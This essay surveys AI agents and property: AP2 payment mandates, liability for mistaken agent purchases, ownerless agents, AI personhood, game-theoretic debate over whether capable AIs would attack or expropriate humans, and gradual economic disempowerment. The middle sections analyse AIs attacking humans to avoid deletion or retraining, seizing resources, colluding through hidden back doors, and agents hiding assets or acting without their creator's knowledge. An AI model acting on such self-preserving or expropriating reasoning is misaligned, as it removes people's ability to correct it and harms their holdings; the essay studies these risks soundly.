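The balance is rival because the same money can't be spent twice, but several parties can hold copies of the key. If an operator gives an agent a key and keeps a copy, either of them can spend the whole balance, and whoever spends first gets the benefit. The agent could gain exclusive possession by moving the money to a new key that only it knows. The operator would still have title to the money but could no longer spend it. A court could order a bank to restore the balance, but on most public ledgers nobody can reverse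 a payment, so the operator would need the agent's new key.

### A payment under Google's protocol

Most shopping agents don't need that much control. In September 2025, Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol, AP2, which lets agents pay with a user's card or account within limits. Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026) reports that Google has since contributed the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards group, where members from Mastercard and Visa chair the working group on payments.

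The protocol centres on *mandates*, which are signed statements of what an agent may buy and how much it may pay. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes how an agent makes a purchase while the user is away:

1. The agent drafts an *open* mandate, which sets limits but leaves the final purchase undecided.
2. A trusted screen, which must not run on a language model, shows the limits to the user for approval. The approved mandate names the agent's own signing key, so no other agent can use it.
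3. The agent chooses goods, and the merchant signs an offer with the items and price.
4. The agent signs a *closed* mandate for that exact purchase.
5. The merchant checks the goods against the user's limits. The company that holds the user's payment details checks the amount and the payee, and releases the details only if they comply.

If the user is present, she approves the final purchase herself and no open mandate is necessary.

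The limits can cover the price, the total budget, the permitted merchants, the dates and how often the agent may pay. In a worked example in AP2's *Payment Mandate*, an agent may pay one named merchant up to $200 within an hour. The agent signs a payment of $199 thirteen seconds after the mandate is created. A charge of $201 would fail the check, as would a payment to another merchant.

A mandate can be copied, so it has a double-spending problem. An agent that used a $200 mandate with five merchants at once could spend $1,000. AP2 forbids the agent to present a mandate again unless the first attempt was rejected, but this rule is weak protection because the protocol treats the agent as a potential attacker. A budget for repeated payments works only if someone keeps a running total.

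A mandate gives the agent the power to spend the user's money, but not ownership of it. In Schlager and Ostrom's terms, the agent is at most an "authorized user", because the user sets the limits and decides who may act under them. Like a lease, the power expires after a set time. The user owns any unspent money and the goods the agent buys.

### Who pays for a mistaken purchase

AP2 lets payment networks decide who bears a loss and supplies evidence for the dispute. The protocol's first version distinguishes two kinds of mistake. If an agent picks blue shoes instead of red and the user approves the order, her signature shows that she accepted the blue ones. If the agent buys them without her approval, in breach of its mandate, comparing the mandate with the order will show the discrepancy.

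The evidence is less useful when a purchase stays within every limit and is still wrong. *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (Wagman, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent with $5,000 to spend on a family holiday. It books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. The user authorised every payment, and every merchant delivered what the agent ordered.

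The source of the evidence may also be a problem. AP2 lets a trusted agent provider sign the limits in place of the user, and the signing key in the worked example carries the provider's label. If the user and the provider then disagree about what the user approved, the main record comes from a company that might have to pay.

US law mostly settles the matter between the user and her bank. Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* explains the rules, which depend on the payment method.

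| Payment | Rule if the agent exceeds its instructions | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer from a consumer's bank account | The law presumes that the user authorised it if she gave the agent her credentials | The user |
| Consumer credit card | The charge counts as authorised if the agent had actual, implied or apparent authority, but the user can dispute goods that she did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed | The merchant if the dispute succeeds, otherwise the user |
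| Wire transfer or commercial payment | The order generally binds the customer if the bank followed an agreed, commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith | The customer |

The law does not settle whether the user can then recover the money from the agent's provider. Wagman suggests assigning the loss in advance to whichever party could have prevented the mistake most cheaply. The card industry similarly moved certain fraud losses to whichever party had not adopted chip cards. OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, which launched in November 2026, avoids much of the problem for now by asking the user to approve every purchase.

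Often nobody can prove what the user told the agent to do. In an example from Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), a user tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one anyway. The shop sees a valid login that the user approved weeks earlier. Only the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy. A Senate bill, the AI AGENT Act of July 2026, would generally require agents that act for users to keep records of their actions, and would treat the agents' authority as limited and revocable. But it would not expressly require records that link the instruction to the shop and the payment service.

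### Agents with no traceable owner

All these rules assume that someone can find the person behind the agent. Fagan asks what should happen when agents create other agents, or when the record of ownership is lost. In his example, a company called Parent builds Orphan AI, a program that looks for gaps between existing patents, and tells it to make a profit. Without Parent's knowledge, the program sets up a company of its own and sells medical software based on discoveries that it kept to itself. (Fagan has to assume a change in the law here, since a program cannot set up such a company today.)

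The economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that nobody owns agents that arise without a human's instruction. He and Fagan both worry that untaxed, ownerless agents would undercut people and agents that pay tax. But Fagan thinks existing property law gives these agents an owner through *accession*, which assigns a new thing to the owner of whatever it is most closely connected to. A calf belongs to the owner of the cow, and by the same rule the new company and its profits belong to Parent.

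The analogy is loose, because a calf needs its mother while a spawned agent can run anywhere and do entirely different work. Fagan notes that, for Hume, a "separate and independent" existence can make one part of a compound object more important than the rest, which would favour Orphan. Fagan still decides for Parent, mainly because Parent would invest less in building such programs if it could not keep the profits.

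That reasoning fails when nobody can trace the agent to a creator. Its creator may have lost track of it, another agent may have produced it without any identifying marks, or someone may have hidden the link to avoid tax and liability. If the code is on a firm's private server, Fagan thinks the firm should own it, since the code probably originated there. If it runs on a commercial cloud such as Amazon's, he prefers *first possession*, under which the first party to decrypt the code and take control becomes the owner. Amazon has no special claim because it doesn't control the agent and has no more reason than others to improve it.

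If an agent would be worth 100 to a new owner and decryption costs 60, somebody will capture it for the profit. If decryption costs 130, nobody will try without a bounty of more than 30. Fagan proposes that governments or charities offer bounties where the benefits justify them. He thinks making the government the default owner would achieve nothing, because the government would still have to capture the agent and would have no competitors pushing it to act quickly.

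Under a first-possession rule, developers would start to expect losses once agents were known to go missing, and this would discourage some of them from building agents. By Fagan's own arithmetic, a 10 percent chance of losing an agent worth 100 lowers its expected value to 90, so a developer who would have to spend 91 won't build it. Fagan holds that accidental loss doesn't discourage development, but he assumes that developers don't expect it. The rule would also reward anyone who could erase an agent's ownership record and then capture the agent, much as the mining codes rewarded claim jumpers who could show that a claim was abandoned. Fagan acknowledges that computer crime law would have to change to permit captures.

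Taking over an agent's code might not give the new owner control of its money, either. If the key to the agent's wallet is stored elsewhere, the new owner could have title to the funds but no way to spend them.

### Personhood in parts

In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) propose holding the ownerless agent itself accountable. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can grant separately, just as Schlager and Ostrom divided property into distinct rights. An agent could then make contracts and face sanctions without having a vote, and nobody would have to decide whether it is conscious.

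Leibo and colleagues model their proposal on the arrest of ships. A ship can do great damage while its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, so maritime law lets a claimant sue the ship itself. If the owner doesn't appear and pay, the court can sell the ship to cover the claim. The researchers imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it caused harm, a court could seize its operating funds or "arrest" its software. The agent would need to be *addressable*, meaning that others can identify it, communicate with it and make it bear consequences. A cryptographic identity or registration with an authority could provide this.

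Personhood can also consist mainly of protections. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, in recognition of its place in the life of local Māori. Leibo and colleagues think a community might one day feel similar duties toward an AI that had preserved its history for generations. (Others defend rights for agents as a means to human safety.)

Owners could use such agents to escape liability. Suppose a job earns $5,000 but has a 10 percent chance of causing $100,000 of harm. An owner who is fully liable expects to lose $5,000 and turns it down. If only the agent is liable and it holds $1,000, the owner expects to gain $4,900, and the victims bear nearly all the risk. The proposal is easier to defend if the agent's liability adds to the owner's instead of replacing it, as California's rule would require for anyone who developed or used the agent. Fagan notes that courts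 can already hold people personally liable when they misuse a company. Lawmakers could also require an agent to carry insurance before it makes contracts.

Fagan raises a harder problem, that an agent with legal personality could evade its debts just as a human owner might. It could create untraceable agents, have them collect its income and leave itself with nothing to seize. Unlike a ship, which has to enter a port eventually, software can run from a copy elsewhere. Registration would help if banks and merchants refused to deal with unregistered agents, but it would not affect agents that trade only with one another.

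The Ohio bill would rule out even this limited version, because it would bar AI systems from bearing liability as well as from owning property. The Regulatory Review criticises such laws as premature and too categorical. These laws keep attention on the people behind an agent, but they give a victim no remedy when no such person can be found. Visa's rules are meant to prevent that situation without making agents legal persons. According to Mondaq, a company that lets users pay through agents must register with Visa, verify each user's instructions and keep records. A victim can therefore pursue that company if the agent pays by card, but an agent that holds its own key to a public ledger can pay without Visa's permission.

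## Would agents that respect property respect human holdings?

AI agents could respect one another's property and still take everything people own, without consent or payment (*expropriation*). People's legal title to what their agents hold protects them only as long as someone can enforce it. Writers on AI risk disagree about whether very capable agents would have reasons of their own to leave human property alone. Nobody has observed such agents, so the arguments rest on game theory and comparisons with history and animals.

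### When attack is each side's best move

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) models a conflict between humanity and AIs that are roughly as capable as people and have goals their owners don't want. Such AIs might win but could not count on it. Under current law an AI is its owner's property, so a company may delete or retrain an AI it owns, and courts and police would take the company's side. In the model, each side can either ignore the other or *attack*, which means trying to disable the other permanently.

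| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AIs |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs ignore the humans | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If the humans ignore the AIs, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by not attacking. If the humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and 0 by not attacking. The humans face the same payoffs, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each if neither had attacked. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. Threatening to punish the AIs doesn't deter them any further, because they already expect the humans to shut them down.

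The numbers are invented, and only their order matters to the result. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that a different game could describe the conflict. For example, if a two-sided war left each side worse off than surrender, the game would be hawk-dove. They use the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

### Why a right not to be harmed changes little

Suppose the law forbade people to delete an AI or change its goals without its consent, but still let owners put it to work full time. Salib and Goldstein model this as a transfer of 1,500 from humans to AIs when the humans exploit the AIs and the AIs obey. The transfer leaves the AIs with 1,500, more than the 1,000 they would get by fighting, and the humans with 3,500, more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AIs alone. Neither side gains by changing its strategy, so the two sides remain at peace in the model.

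This peace depends on the exact payoffs. The transfer has to exceed 1,000, or the AIs will fight. It also has to leave the humans with more than 3,000, or they will stop exploiting the AIs, and the AIs would then do best by attacking. Both conditions can hold only if a one-sided attack is worth more than 4,000.

The right also takes from humans whatever it gives the AIs, so the AIs would have reason to expect humans to repeal it. They would have even more reason if they were growing stronger, since humans might want to strike while they still could.

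### How trade could change the incentives

Humans and AIs couldn't solve the problem by signing a contract not to attack each other, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. Courts could enforce smaller, ordinary contracts. For example, an AI might agree to design a vaccine in return for computer time to spend on its own goals, and either party could sue if the other broke the agreement. Salib and Goldstein would therefore give AIs the right to make contracts, own what they earn, and sue anyone who damages them or their property.

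In one model, each trade gives each side a payoff of 3, while an attack gives the attacker 5,000 but ends all trade. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, more than it would have gained by attacking. Humans also benefit from the rights that let AIs trade, so they have less reason to repeal those rights than to repeal a bare right not to be harmed.

Salib and Goldstein also cite an experiment in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. The result supports the general idea that trade discourages conflict, but it is weak evidence about trade between people and advanced AIs, whose abilities might differ greatly.

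### How much future trade has to be worth

The model leaves out *discounting*, which means counting later gains for less than earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting would generally just mean that more trades were needed, but that is true only if the discount is tiny. If each trade counts for a fraction δ of the one before, an endless series of trades is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. If δ is 0.999, the total never passes 3,000.

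The threshold is a discount of about 20 percent a year with one trade a day, and about 3 percent with one trade a week. An AI that made one trade a day and expected a newer model to take over its work in a year would stand to gain only 1,095 from trade.

The model also assumes that an attacker ends up with 5,000 in total, no matter how much it had already earned from trade. If it could keep those earnings, past trades would give it no reason to refrain, so the remaining trade would have to be worth more than 5,000 at every point to prevent an attack.

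Even when trade is worth more than attacking, each side would rather attack than go on trading with a partner that is about to attack. The more trade is worth, the less confident a side needs to be that its partner won't attack. If lasting trade is worth 5,001 to each side, the payoffs in the table imply that a side should trade only if it is at least 99.9 percent sure. At 6,000 it needs to be 50 percent sure, and at 15,000 only 9 percent. Salib and Goldstein recognise that war remains a stable outcome. They think granting AIs rights would help by signalling that humans intend to trade.

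The most doubtful assumption is that people will always have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein rely on *comparative advantage*. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but that would cost her $500 in lost fees, so she pays a slower accountant $300. Similarly, an AI that is short of chips might hire people to maintain its servers even if it could do the job better itself, because human labor doesn't require chips. But people do need energy, and Salib and Goldstein concede that an AI short of energy would do better to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

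### The fear of being next

Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, drops the assumption that AIs need human labour. People could live entirely on income from land and shares, and he thinks AIs would still have a reason not to take these assets. If AIs expropriated people, each AI would worry that it might be next, and others would stop working and investing. (Assadi works for Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories.)

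Assadi's main example is Alaska, where private and state property is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could change the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they could win a war if Alaska resisted. Assadi thinks they hold back partly because they care about Alaskans, but more because they know that seizing Alaskans' property would destroy trust in everyone's property. He calls secure property a *focal point*, which works like a convention in Hume's sense.

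Assadi also points to War Communism, the policy under which the Bolsheviks seized factories and grain between 1918 and 1921. In the AXRP podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, he says that industrial output fell by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent. Russia was fighting a civil war at the time, so the policy can't account for the whole collapse. The Bolsheviks also took from people who were producing things. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objects that property rights are valuable because they encourage useful work, which is no reason to protect people who do none.

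An AI's fear of losing its own property next also has to outweigh what it would gain by taking human property. Suppose an AI owns 100 and its share of the human property would be 5. It does better to refrain only if the precedent would raise its own risk of losing everything by at least about 5 percentage points. If its share would be 100, the added risk would have to exceed 50 points. On these numbers, fear protects people least while they own most of the world's wealth, although AIs would probably also depend more on human cooperation then.

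### Who else could keep property rights

Assadi considers three arrangements that AIs might adopt instead of the existing system.

- *Rights for a single superintelligent AI.* An AI that overtook the rest of the world within days would have no other agents to worry about. Assadi thinks this would require AI to improve its own software in a runaway process. As of January 2026 he put the chance of that at 5 to 10 percent, because AI progress has also depended on more chips and data, whose supply could not grow as fast.
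- *Rights for AIs that coordinate far better than people.* AIs that could act as one would have no need for the existing rules. Assadi answers that even rational parties fail to reach agreements when they have private information or cannot bind themselves to keep a promise. AIs could jointly build a "treaty bot" to enforce a deal, but one of them might hide a back door in it.
- *Rights for AIs only.* Assadi sees no reason why alliances should form along this line and not between mixed groups of people and AIs. He warns that denying AIs rights could create the division, as slavery did in Haiti, where the country's first ruler ordered the killing of the French in 1804.

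Assadi's argument works only if the AIs would lose more than they gained by switching to one of these arrangements. He thinks this is most likely if AI develops gradually, if there are many AIs with different levels of ability, and if they join the same property system as people. Salib and Goldstein instead treat all AIs as one player, and suggest that millions of copies of the first human-level system might actually act as one. If so, those copies would have no other AI to fear, and Assadi's argument would fail.

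### Property among AIs alone

In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson argued that people should want future AIs above all to be law-abiding. But an AI could obey the law perfectly even if the law gave people no property.

*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes how AIs could respect one another's property but not that of humans. When a man takes eggs from a hen in his barn, nobody concludes that he is a thief. Similarly, an AI could take human property without giving other AIs any reason to distrust it.

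AIs might also have better ways to judge one another than by past behaviour. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that AIs could inspect each other's minds, or jointly design a new AI to represent them both. People could not take part in such deals because they couldn't tell an honest design from a fraudulent one. Assadi doubts that inspection would settle much, since neural networks are opaque even to themselves. This objection is fair for networks like today's, but AIs might redesign themselves to be easier to check.

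The same page describes a hypothetical city whose laws give mice most of the property and let them make the big decisions, and predicts that the human residents would soon hold nearly all the power. This is a good argument that law alone cannot keep the powerless in charge, but a weaker argument that they must lose their property. Young children, for example, keep inheritances they could never defend. However, the adults who protect them care about children and were once children, and AIs might have neither reason to protect people.

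### If AIs learn to coordinate in new ways

In the interview, Filan compares people's position with that of animals. People don't trade with ants, although ants could do useful work such as cleaning pipes. Assadi thinks this is because ants can't understand an offer, whereas people can. Filan replies that AIs might be as far ahead of people in coordination as people are ahead of ants. For example, they might simulate a possible partner thousands of times to find out whether it would cheat.

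Assadi's main answer is that less sophisticated traders keep their rights if they started out in the same system. Someone selling ice cream on a beach may understand nothing about Amazon's corporate structure or software, yet Amazon doesn't take the ice cream. Property can therefore be secure despite a large gap in sophistication. But a court would protect the seller, and the people who run Amazon are subject to that court. It is less clear what would happen if AIs ran the courts.

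Filan also points out that pigs seem to understand not wanting to die, and people kill them anyway. Assadi answers that animals don't follow a rule against killing, so there is no reciprocity. But his argument for protecting people relies on the stronger party's fear of someone stronger still, not on reciprocity, and people who expect smarter AIs have the same reason to set a good example by treating pigs well. Assadi replies that most people have never thought about this, whereas AIs will know from the start that better AIs are coming. Filan's impression is that most people who work on AI risk still eat meat, though they have certainly thought about it. This counts slightly against Assadi, but one person's diet does little to establish a norm.

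### What conquerors took

Assadi argues that even conquerors rarely take everything. Some Indian royal houses kept their lands throughout British rule. The Mongols considered killing the people of China and turning the country into pasture, but an adviser persuaded them to tax the Chinese instead. These cases are less reassuring than they look because the conquerors spared people who could work, pay taxes or help them govern, and people would have much less to offer if human labour became worthless.

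The closest case to total expropriation that Assadi has found is the British colonisation of Tasmania in the nineteenth century. Rising seas had cut the island off about 12,000 years earlier, and he says that its small population had lost many technologies, though scholars dispute some of these losses. The Tasmanians had no central government for the British to negotiate with. Many died in scattered fighting, and the colonists moved the few survivors to a penal colony, where most of them died. (Assadi calls the Tasmanians "basically extinct", but people of Aboriginal Tasmanian descent still live there.)

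Assadi thinks this case differs from that of AI because the gap in technology was enormous from the beginning and the two peoples had never shared a property system. Filan notes that the gap between people and AIs may eventually become just as large. If it does, only the shared property system would remain to protect people.

Sharing a system with the United States did not protect the Cherokee. In Assadi's account, they had signed treaties with it and adopted modern farming and American-style government. Andrew Jackson's administration took their land anyway and sent them to Oklahoma. Assadi considers this irrational as well as unjust, because it taught tribes farther west not to trust American promises and made later wars more costly.

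But those costs came from other tribes. If expropriation makes everyone fear being next, white landowners should have feared for their own land, and Assadi offers no evidence that they did. They seem to have felt safe because they saw a clear line between themselves and the Cherokee. AIs might draw a similar line between themselves and people.

### Taking only part

AIs might also take some human property and leave the rest. Before Jackson, Thomas Jefferson planned to teach the tribes a kind of farming that needed perhaps a tenth of their land, and to get the rest through what Assadi calls a semi-coerced sale. Assadi thinks this plan was economically rational, though he doesn't claim it was just. If it was rational, then rational AIs might treat people in a similar way.

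The threat of war can change who holds property even if no war happens. In an example from Salib and Goldstein, war would destroy 20 percent of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest, so each could expect 40 percent from fighting. If the AIs' chance of winning were 90 percent, they could expect 72 percent from war, and humans 8 percent. Any settlement that both sides preferred to war would then leave humans with between 8 and 28 percent, even if they had started with much more.

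One seizure could also lead to others. Filan imagines that each AI has a 0.5 percent chance of seizing someone's property, and that once one has done it, the others have less reason to hold back. With 100 independent AIs, the chance that at least one starts is 39 percent, and with 500 it is 92 percent. Assadi's argument depends on there being many AIs so that none can dominate, but adding more also makes a first seizure more likely. He suggests that AIs might police one another to protect the system.

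Assadi puts the risk of human extinction or slavery at roughly 5 to 10 percent if AIs have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. These are guesses, and they leave out smaller seizures of human property. He also expects AIs to end up with most property anyway by earning and investing more, which would shrink humans' share lawfully rather than through expropriation.

### What AIs would conclude from a seizure

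Much of the disagreement is about how AIs would interpret the expropriation of humans. If they saw it as AIs taking from humans, no AI would have reason to expect the same treatment. But if they saw it as the useful taking from the useless, any AI that expected to become obsolete would have reason to fear losing its own holdings.

The distinction between humans and AIs seems easy for AIs to use in deciding whose property to respect, because both sides can see it, as the hawk-dove game requires, and an AI is in no danger of becoming human. It would be harder to use if people and AIs owned shares in the same companies, because seizing the humans' shares could frighten the other investors or disrupt the business. Digital copies of human minds would blur the distinction further, since they might work alongside AIs and be as easy to upgrade.

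Some AIs may also not fear becoming obsolete. Filan suggests that developers might design AIs to be easy to upgrade, and that progress might reach a limit, so that nothing could outclass the best AIs. Assadi answers that the strongest AIs would still need the weaker ones, which might demand higher wages or go on strike if they saw people lose their property. But the strongest AIs might replace the strikers with copies of themselves. An AI might also not mind becoming obsolete if its successor would inherit its property and pursue the same goals.

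Researchers could test part of this on existing agents. An agent could watch one trading partner take goods from a person and another take the same goods from an AI, and then choose which partner to trust with its own goods. If the comparison with the hen is right, it should distrust only the partner that took from an AI. The researchers could also vary whether the victim did useful work and whether the agent expected a newer model to replace it. But today's language models have learned human attitudes to theft, so even if they distrusted both partners, later agents might not.

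## How human holders could lose out while every right is respected

Even if AI agents never steal, break a contract or expropriate anyone, people could still lose out through bad bargains, falling wages and ordinary legislation. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two degrees of loss. In *relative disempowerment*, people may be richer than they are today but control a shrinking part of the economy. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to afford necessities in an economy that looks prosperous.

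### Worse bargains and slower claims

A person whose agent bargains badly loses a little on each deal. This happened to the owners of weaker agents in Project Deal, who apparently didn't notice. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, cite a preliminary study with a similar result. They expect the gap to matter more as agents come to negotiate as fast as today's share-trading programs.

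Speed alone wouldn't increase the loss. A household that pays 5 percent too much on $40,000 of purchases a year loses $2,000, whether it makes ten purchases or ten thousand. The loss would grow if agents began to haggle over things people now buy at a posted price. It would also grow if the winners spent their gains on better agents. This feedback loop, which worries Tomašev and colleagues, would weaken if good agents became so cheap that paying more bought little extra skill.

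Faster agents could also claim unowned resources first, as speculators did with domain names. Nobody would lose any property, but less would be left for latecomers.

### Wages

Most people live on wages. Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share of US income at about 60 percent and say it has barely moved in a century. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Trammell and the podcaster Patel argue that AI will end this stability.

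Trammell and Patel start from Thomas Piketty's 2013 claim that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past, because capital has needed workers. A third hammer is little use to someone with two hands, so as hammers pile up, each one earns its owner less and the scarce workers earn more. Robots that need no workers would remove this check on inequality. Their owners could keep adding robots without driving returns down much, and capital's share of income would approach 100 percent.

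Few people own much of the relevant capital. The poorest half of American households hold about 1 percent of publicly traded shares, while the wealthiest 1 percent hold 54 percent. Many of the rest have a house as their main asset, which Trammell and Patel consider almost uniquely unsuited to gain from automation. The median US house costs as much as 400 acres of Montana pasture, so most of its value lies in the building and the neighbourhood, not in land that a robot factory could use.

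The economist Brian Albrecht replies in Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) that a labour share of zero is a "knife-edge" case. It requires either that machines replace people perfectly at every task or that capital keeps growing without limit. Capital keeps growing only if new machines always earn enough to cover their loss of value and still reward the saver. The rapid progress that makes robots good enough to replace workers also increases that loss, because it makes last year's robots obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30 percent of its value a year and savers want a 3 percent return, each new machine must earn 33 percent a year, however many machines already exist.

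Albrecht finds it easier to believe that capital's share of income would rise to 70 or 80 percent and stop. Even then, if labour's share fell from 60 to 20 percent, total income would have to triple to keep total wages where they were, which would take 37 years at 3 percent growth. Trammell and Patel accept that wages could be very high in absolute terms even under full automation.

### How a small holding overtakes a large one

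Suppose people hold 90 percent of all wealth and agents hold the other 10 percent. People's holdings grow at 3 percent a year, and agents' holdings grow at 10 percent.

| Years from now | Human wealth | Agents' wealth | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| 33 | 239 | 232 | 51% |
| 50 | 395 | 1,174 | 25% |
| 100 | 1,730 | 137,806 | 1.2% |

The two holdings are equal after about 33 years. Nobody takes anything from people, and they end the century 19 times richer than they began it.

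Human holders may still be unable to buy what they need. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AIs could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. If the price of land rises in line with total wealth, human wealth will buy 56 percent as much land after 33 years as it does at the start, and 1.4 percent as much after a century. Tenants would face the higher price, unlike people who own the land they live on.

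This can happen even if agents are no better at investing than people. If both earn 10 percent, but people spend 7 points of it on living expenses while agents reinvest everything, the table is identical. Large investors may also earn more because they can invest in private companies, whose share of US corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent, according to Trammell and Patel.

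The result depends heavily on the gap between the two rates. If the agents' wealth grew at 5 percent instead of 10, the holdings would take 114 years to become equal. Albrecht's argument also suggests that a 10 percent return would fall as capital piled up.

### Whether agents own or manage

The table matters most if the agents themselves own their 10 percent. Under current US law they own nothing, so that column belongs to their operators. The table then shows a widening gap between people with a stake in fast-growing agent businesses and people without one. Anyone who can buy such a stake can keep up. If people moved half of their 90 percent into investments that grow as fast as the agents' holdings, their share would never fall below about 82 percent.

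Having an agent merely manage the money protects the owner less than it seems to. If the agent earns 10 percent and its provider keeps 7 percentage points in fees, the owner is back to 3 percent. Kulveit and colleagues also expect owners to lose practical control, because AI-run businesses may become too fast and complicated for them to follow.

Trammell and Patel assume that owners stay in charge, and conclude that nearly everything will go to the heirs of whoever is richest when automation arrives, particularly the most patient savers among them. (In *Dos Capital*, a reply to them, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that economic debates about AI often rest on unstated assumptions.) A commenter on their essay, apparently from the *Gradual Disempowerment* team, predicts that AIs will own the capital instead. The commenter argues that rapid change creates new kinds of capital, that investors can't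 buy a share of all of them in advance, and that AIs will know better than people which ones are worth having.

Owners have lost out in this way before. Kulveit and colleagues mention the English landed aristocracy, which was in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs. Those entrepreneurs could own their factories, whereas an AI agent would need a change in the law, or a person or company willing to hold title for it.

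### Influence over the rules

Legislatures can lawfully change what property rights are worth. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments have listened to their citizens partly because they needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A state that could tax AI companies and run its offices and police with AI would need its citizens less. They compare such a state to *rentier states*, which are funded by oil or similar income and can ignore the public. Companies that profit from AI would also have more money for lobbying, as the tobacco industry once did.

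Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive, because power can also come from the ability to destroy things. Advanced AI may, for example, let more people engineer dangerous viruses. They hope societies could find a safer way to keep such power widely shared, much as people started going to the gym when work no longer kept them fit. The commenter on their essay replies that a virus harms people, not computers, and that a state afraid of its citizens would have reason to restrict them. This seems the stronger argument, at least against relying on threats to secure rights.

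Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* counts the feedback that makes matters worse but leaves out the feedback that would slow the decline, such as organised resistance. People may also react before the technology arrives, just as depositors who expect a sound bank to fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money. These reactions make a smooth, unopposed decline less likely, but it remains unclear who would win the conflict. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues expect AI surveillance and policing to make protest less effective, so resistance would probably work best while governments and employers still need people.

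### Growth, trade and transfers

Everyone in the compounding example gets richer, which is its most hopeful feature. People who own shares in the companies that use agents gain from the agents' productivity without having to compete with them.

Trade can also help the less productive side, as when a lawyer hires an accountant to do taxes she could do faster herself. But someone can gain from trade and still not earn enough to live on. Suppose a woman's work is worth $20 a day to an agent, and the land that grows her food could earn $50 a day under solar panels. Working leaves her better off, but her wage won't buy her food, so she will also need to own something or receive a transfer.

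Transfers can preserve a substantial human share of wealth, and they fit within existing property law. In the compounding example, if a government takes 2 percent of the agents' wealth each year and gives it to people, who save it, the human share settles at about 31 percent instead of falling toward zero. With a 5 percent tax, it settles at about 79 percent. Both figures assume that the tax doesn't slow growth. Trammell and Patel add that redistribution should in some ways become easier, because governments would no longer need to encourage hard work by rewarding it.

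Albrecht thinks a tax on capital would hurt workers. If savers insist on 4 percent after tax and the government takes half of the return, a machine must earn 8 percent before anyone will pay for it. Firms build fewer machines, each worker has less equipment, and wages fall. International agreement wouldn't prevent this, since people can avoid the tax by spending their money instead of saving it. The argument is good as long as people work with machines, but it would be much weaker if wages shrank to a tiny share of total income, because the tax could then pay for transfers much larger than the lost wages.

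Capital can also move to places with lower taxes. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal holdings in two countries who puts all new investment into the one with lower taxes. At a 5 percent return, that country would have twice as much of the investor's capital as the other after about a decade, but at a 100 percent return this would take a year. Some capital might move to international waters or into space, beyond the reach of any tax authority.

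### Taxes and caps

| Proposal | Proposed by | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Progressive tax on capital | Trammell and Patel | Slows growth, and needs international agreement |
| Higher tax on large inheritances, subsidies for small ones | Trammell and Patel | Probably discourages saving less than other capital taxes, but never reaches an owner that doesn't die |
| Tax on land and natural resources | Trammell and Patel | Cannot raise more than these resources earn, about 5 percent of income today |
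| Minimum spending, or a cap on inheritances | Trammell and Patel | Acts as a 100 percent tax on saving above the limit, and owners may pass off investment as spending |
| Limits on what AIs may own or which markets they may enter | Kulveit and colleagues | Gives up useful output, so firms and countries gain by evading the limits |
| Progressive tax on AI revenue to support people | Kulveit and colleagues | Makes people depend on a state that needs them less |
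| Retraining, unemployment insurance and a negative income tax | Tomašev and colleagues | Retraining helps only some displaced workers, and the payments need funding |

Kulveit and colleagues regard the limits they propose mostly as stopgaps. A country that gave up the benefits of AI to protect its citizens' influence might end up surrounded by richer countries that hadn't.

### Equal budgets for every user's agent

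Tomašev and colleagues would instead have each user's agent start with the same amount of a special currency to spend on a shared pool of resources, such as processor time and datasets. They borrow the idea of bidding with equal budgets from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. The result is fair if it passes his *envy test*, meaning nobody would prefer another person's purchases and leftover currency to their own.

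Suppose Ana and Ben each get 100 credits. Ana values an evening of processor time at 80 credits and access to a database at 20, while Ben values them at 50 and 60. Ana's agent buys the processor time for 60, and Ben's buys the database for 30. Counting leftover credits, Ana values what she has at 120 and what Ben has at 90. Ben values what he has at 130 and what Ana has at 90, so neither envies the other.

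Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that equal budgets don't make the agents equally good at bidding. People without agents would need another way to take part. A fraudster could also collect many budgets under false names. Preventing that requires proof that each account belongs to a different person, such as an iris scan or vouching by people already verified. Some people will refuse the scan, and a dishonest group could vouch for people who don't exist.

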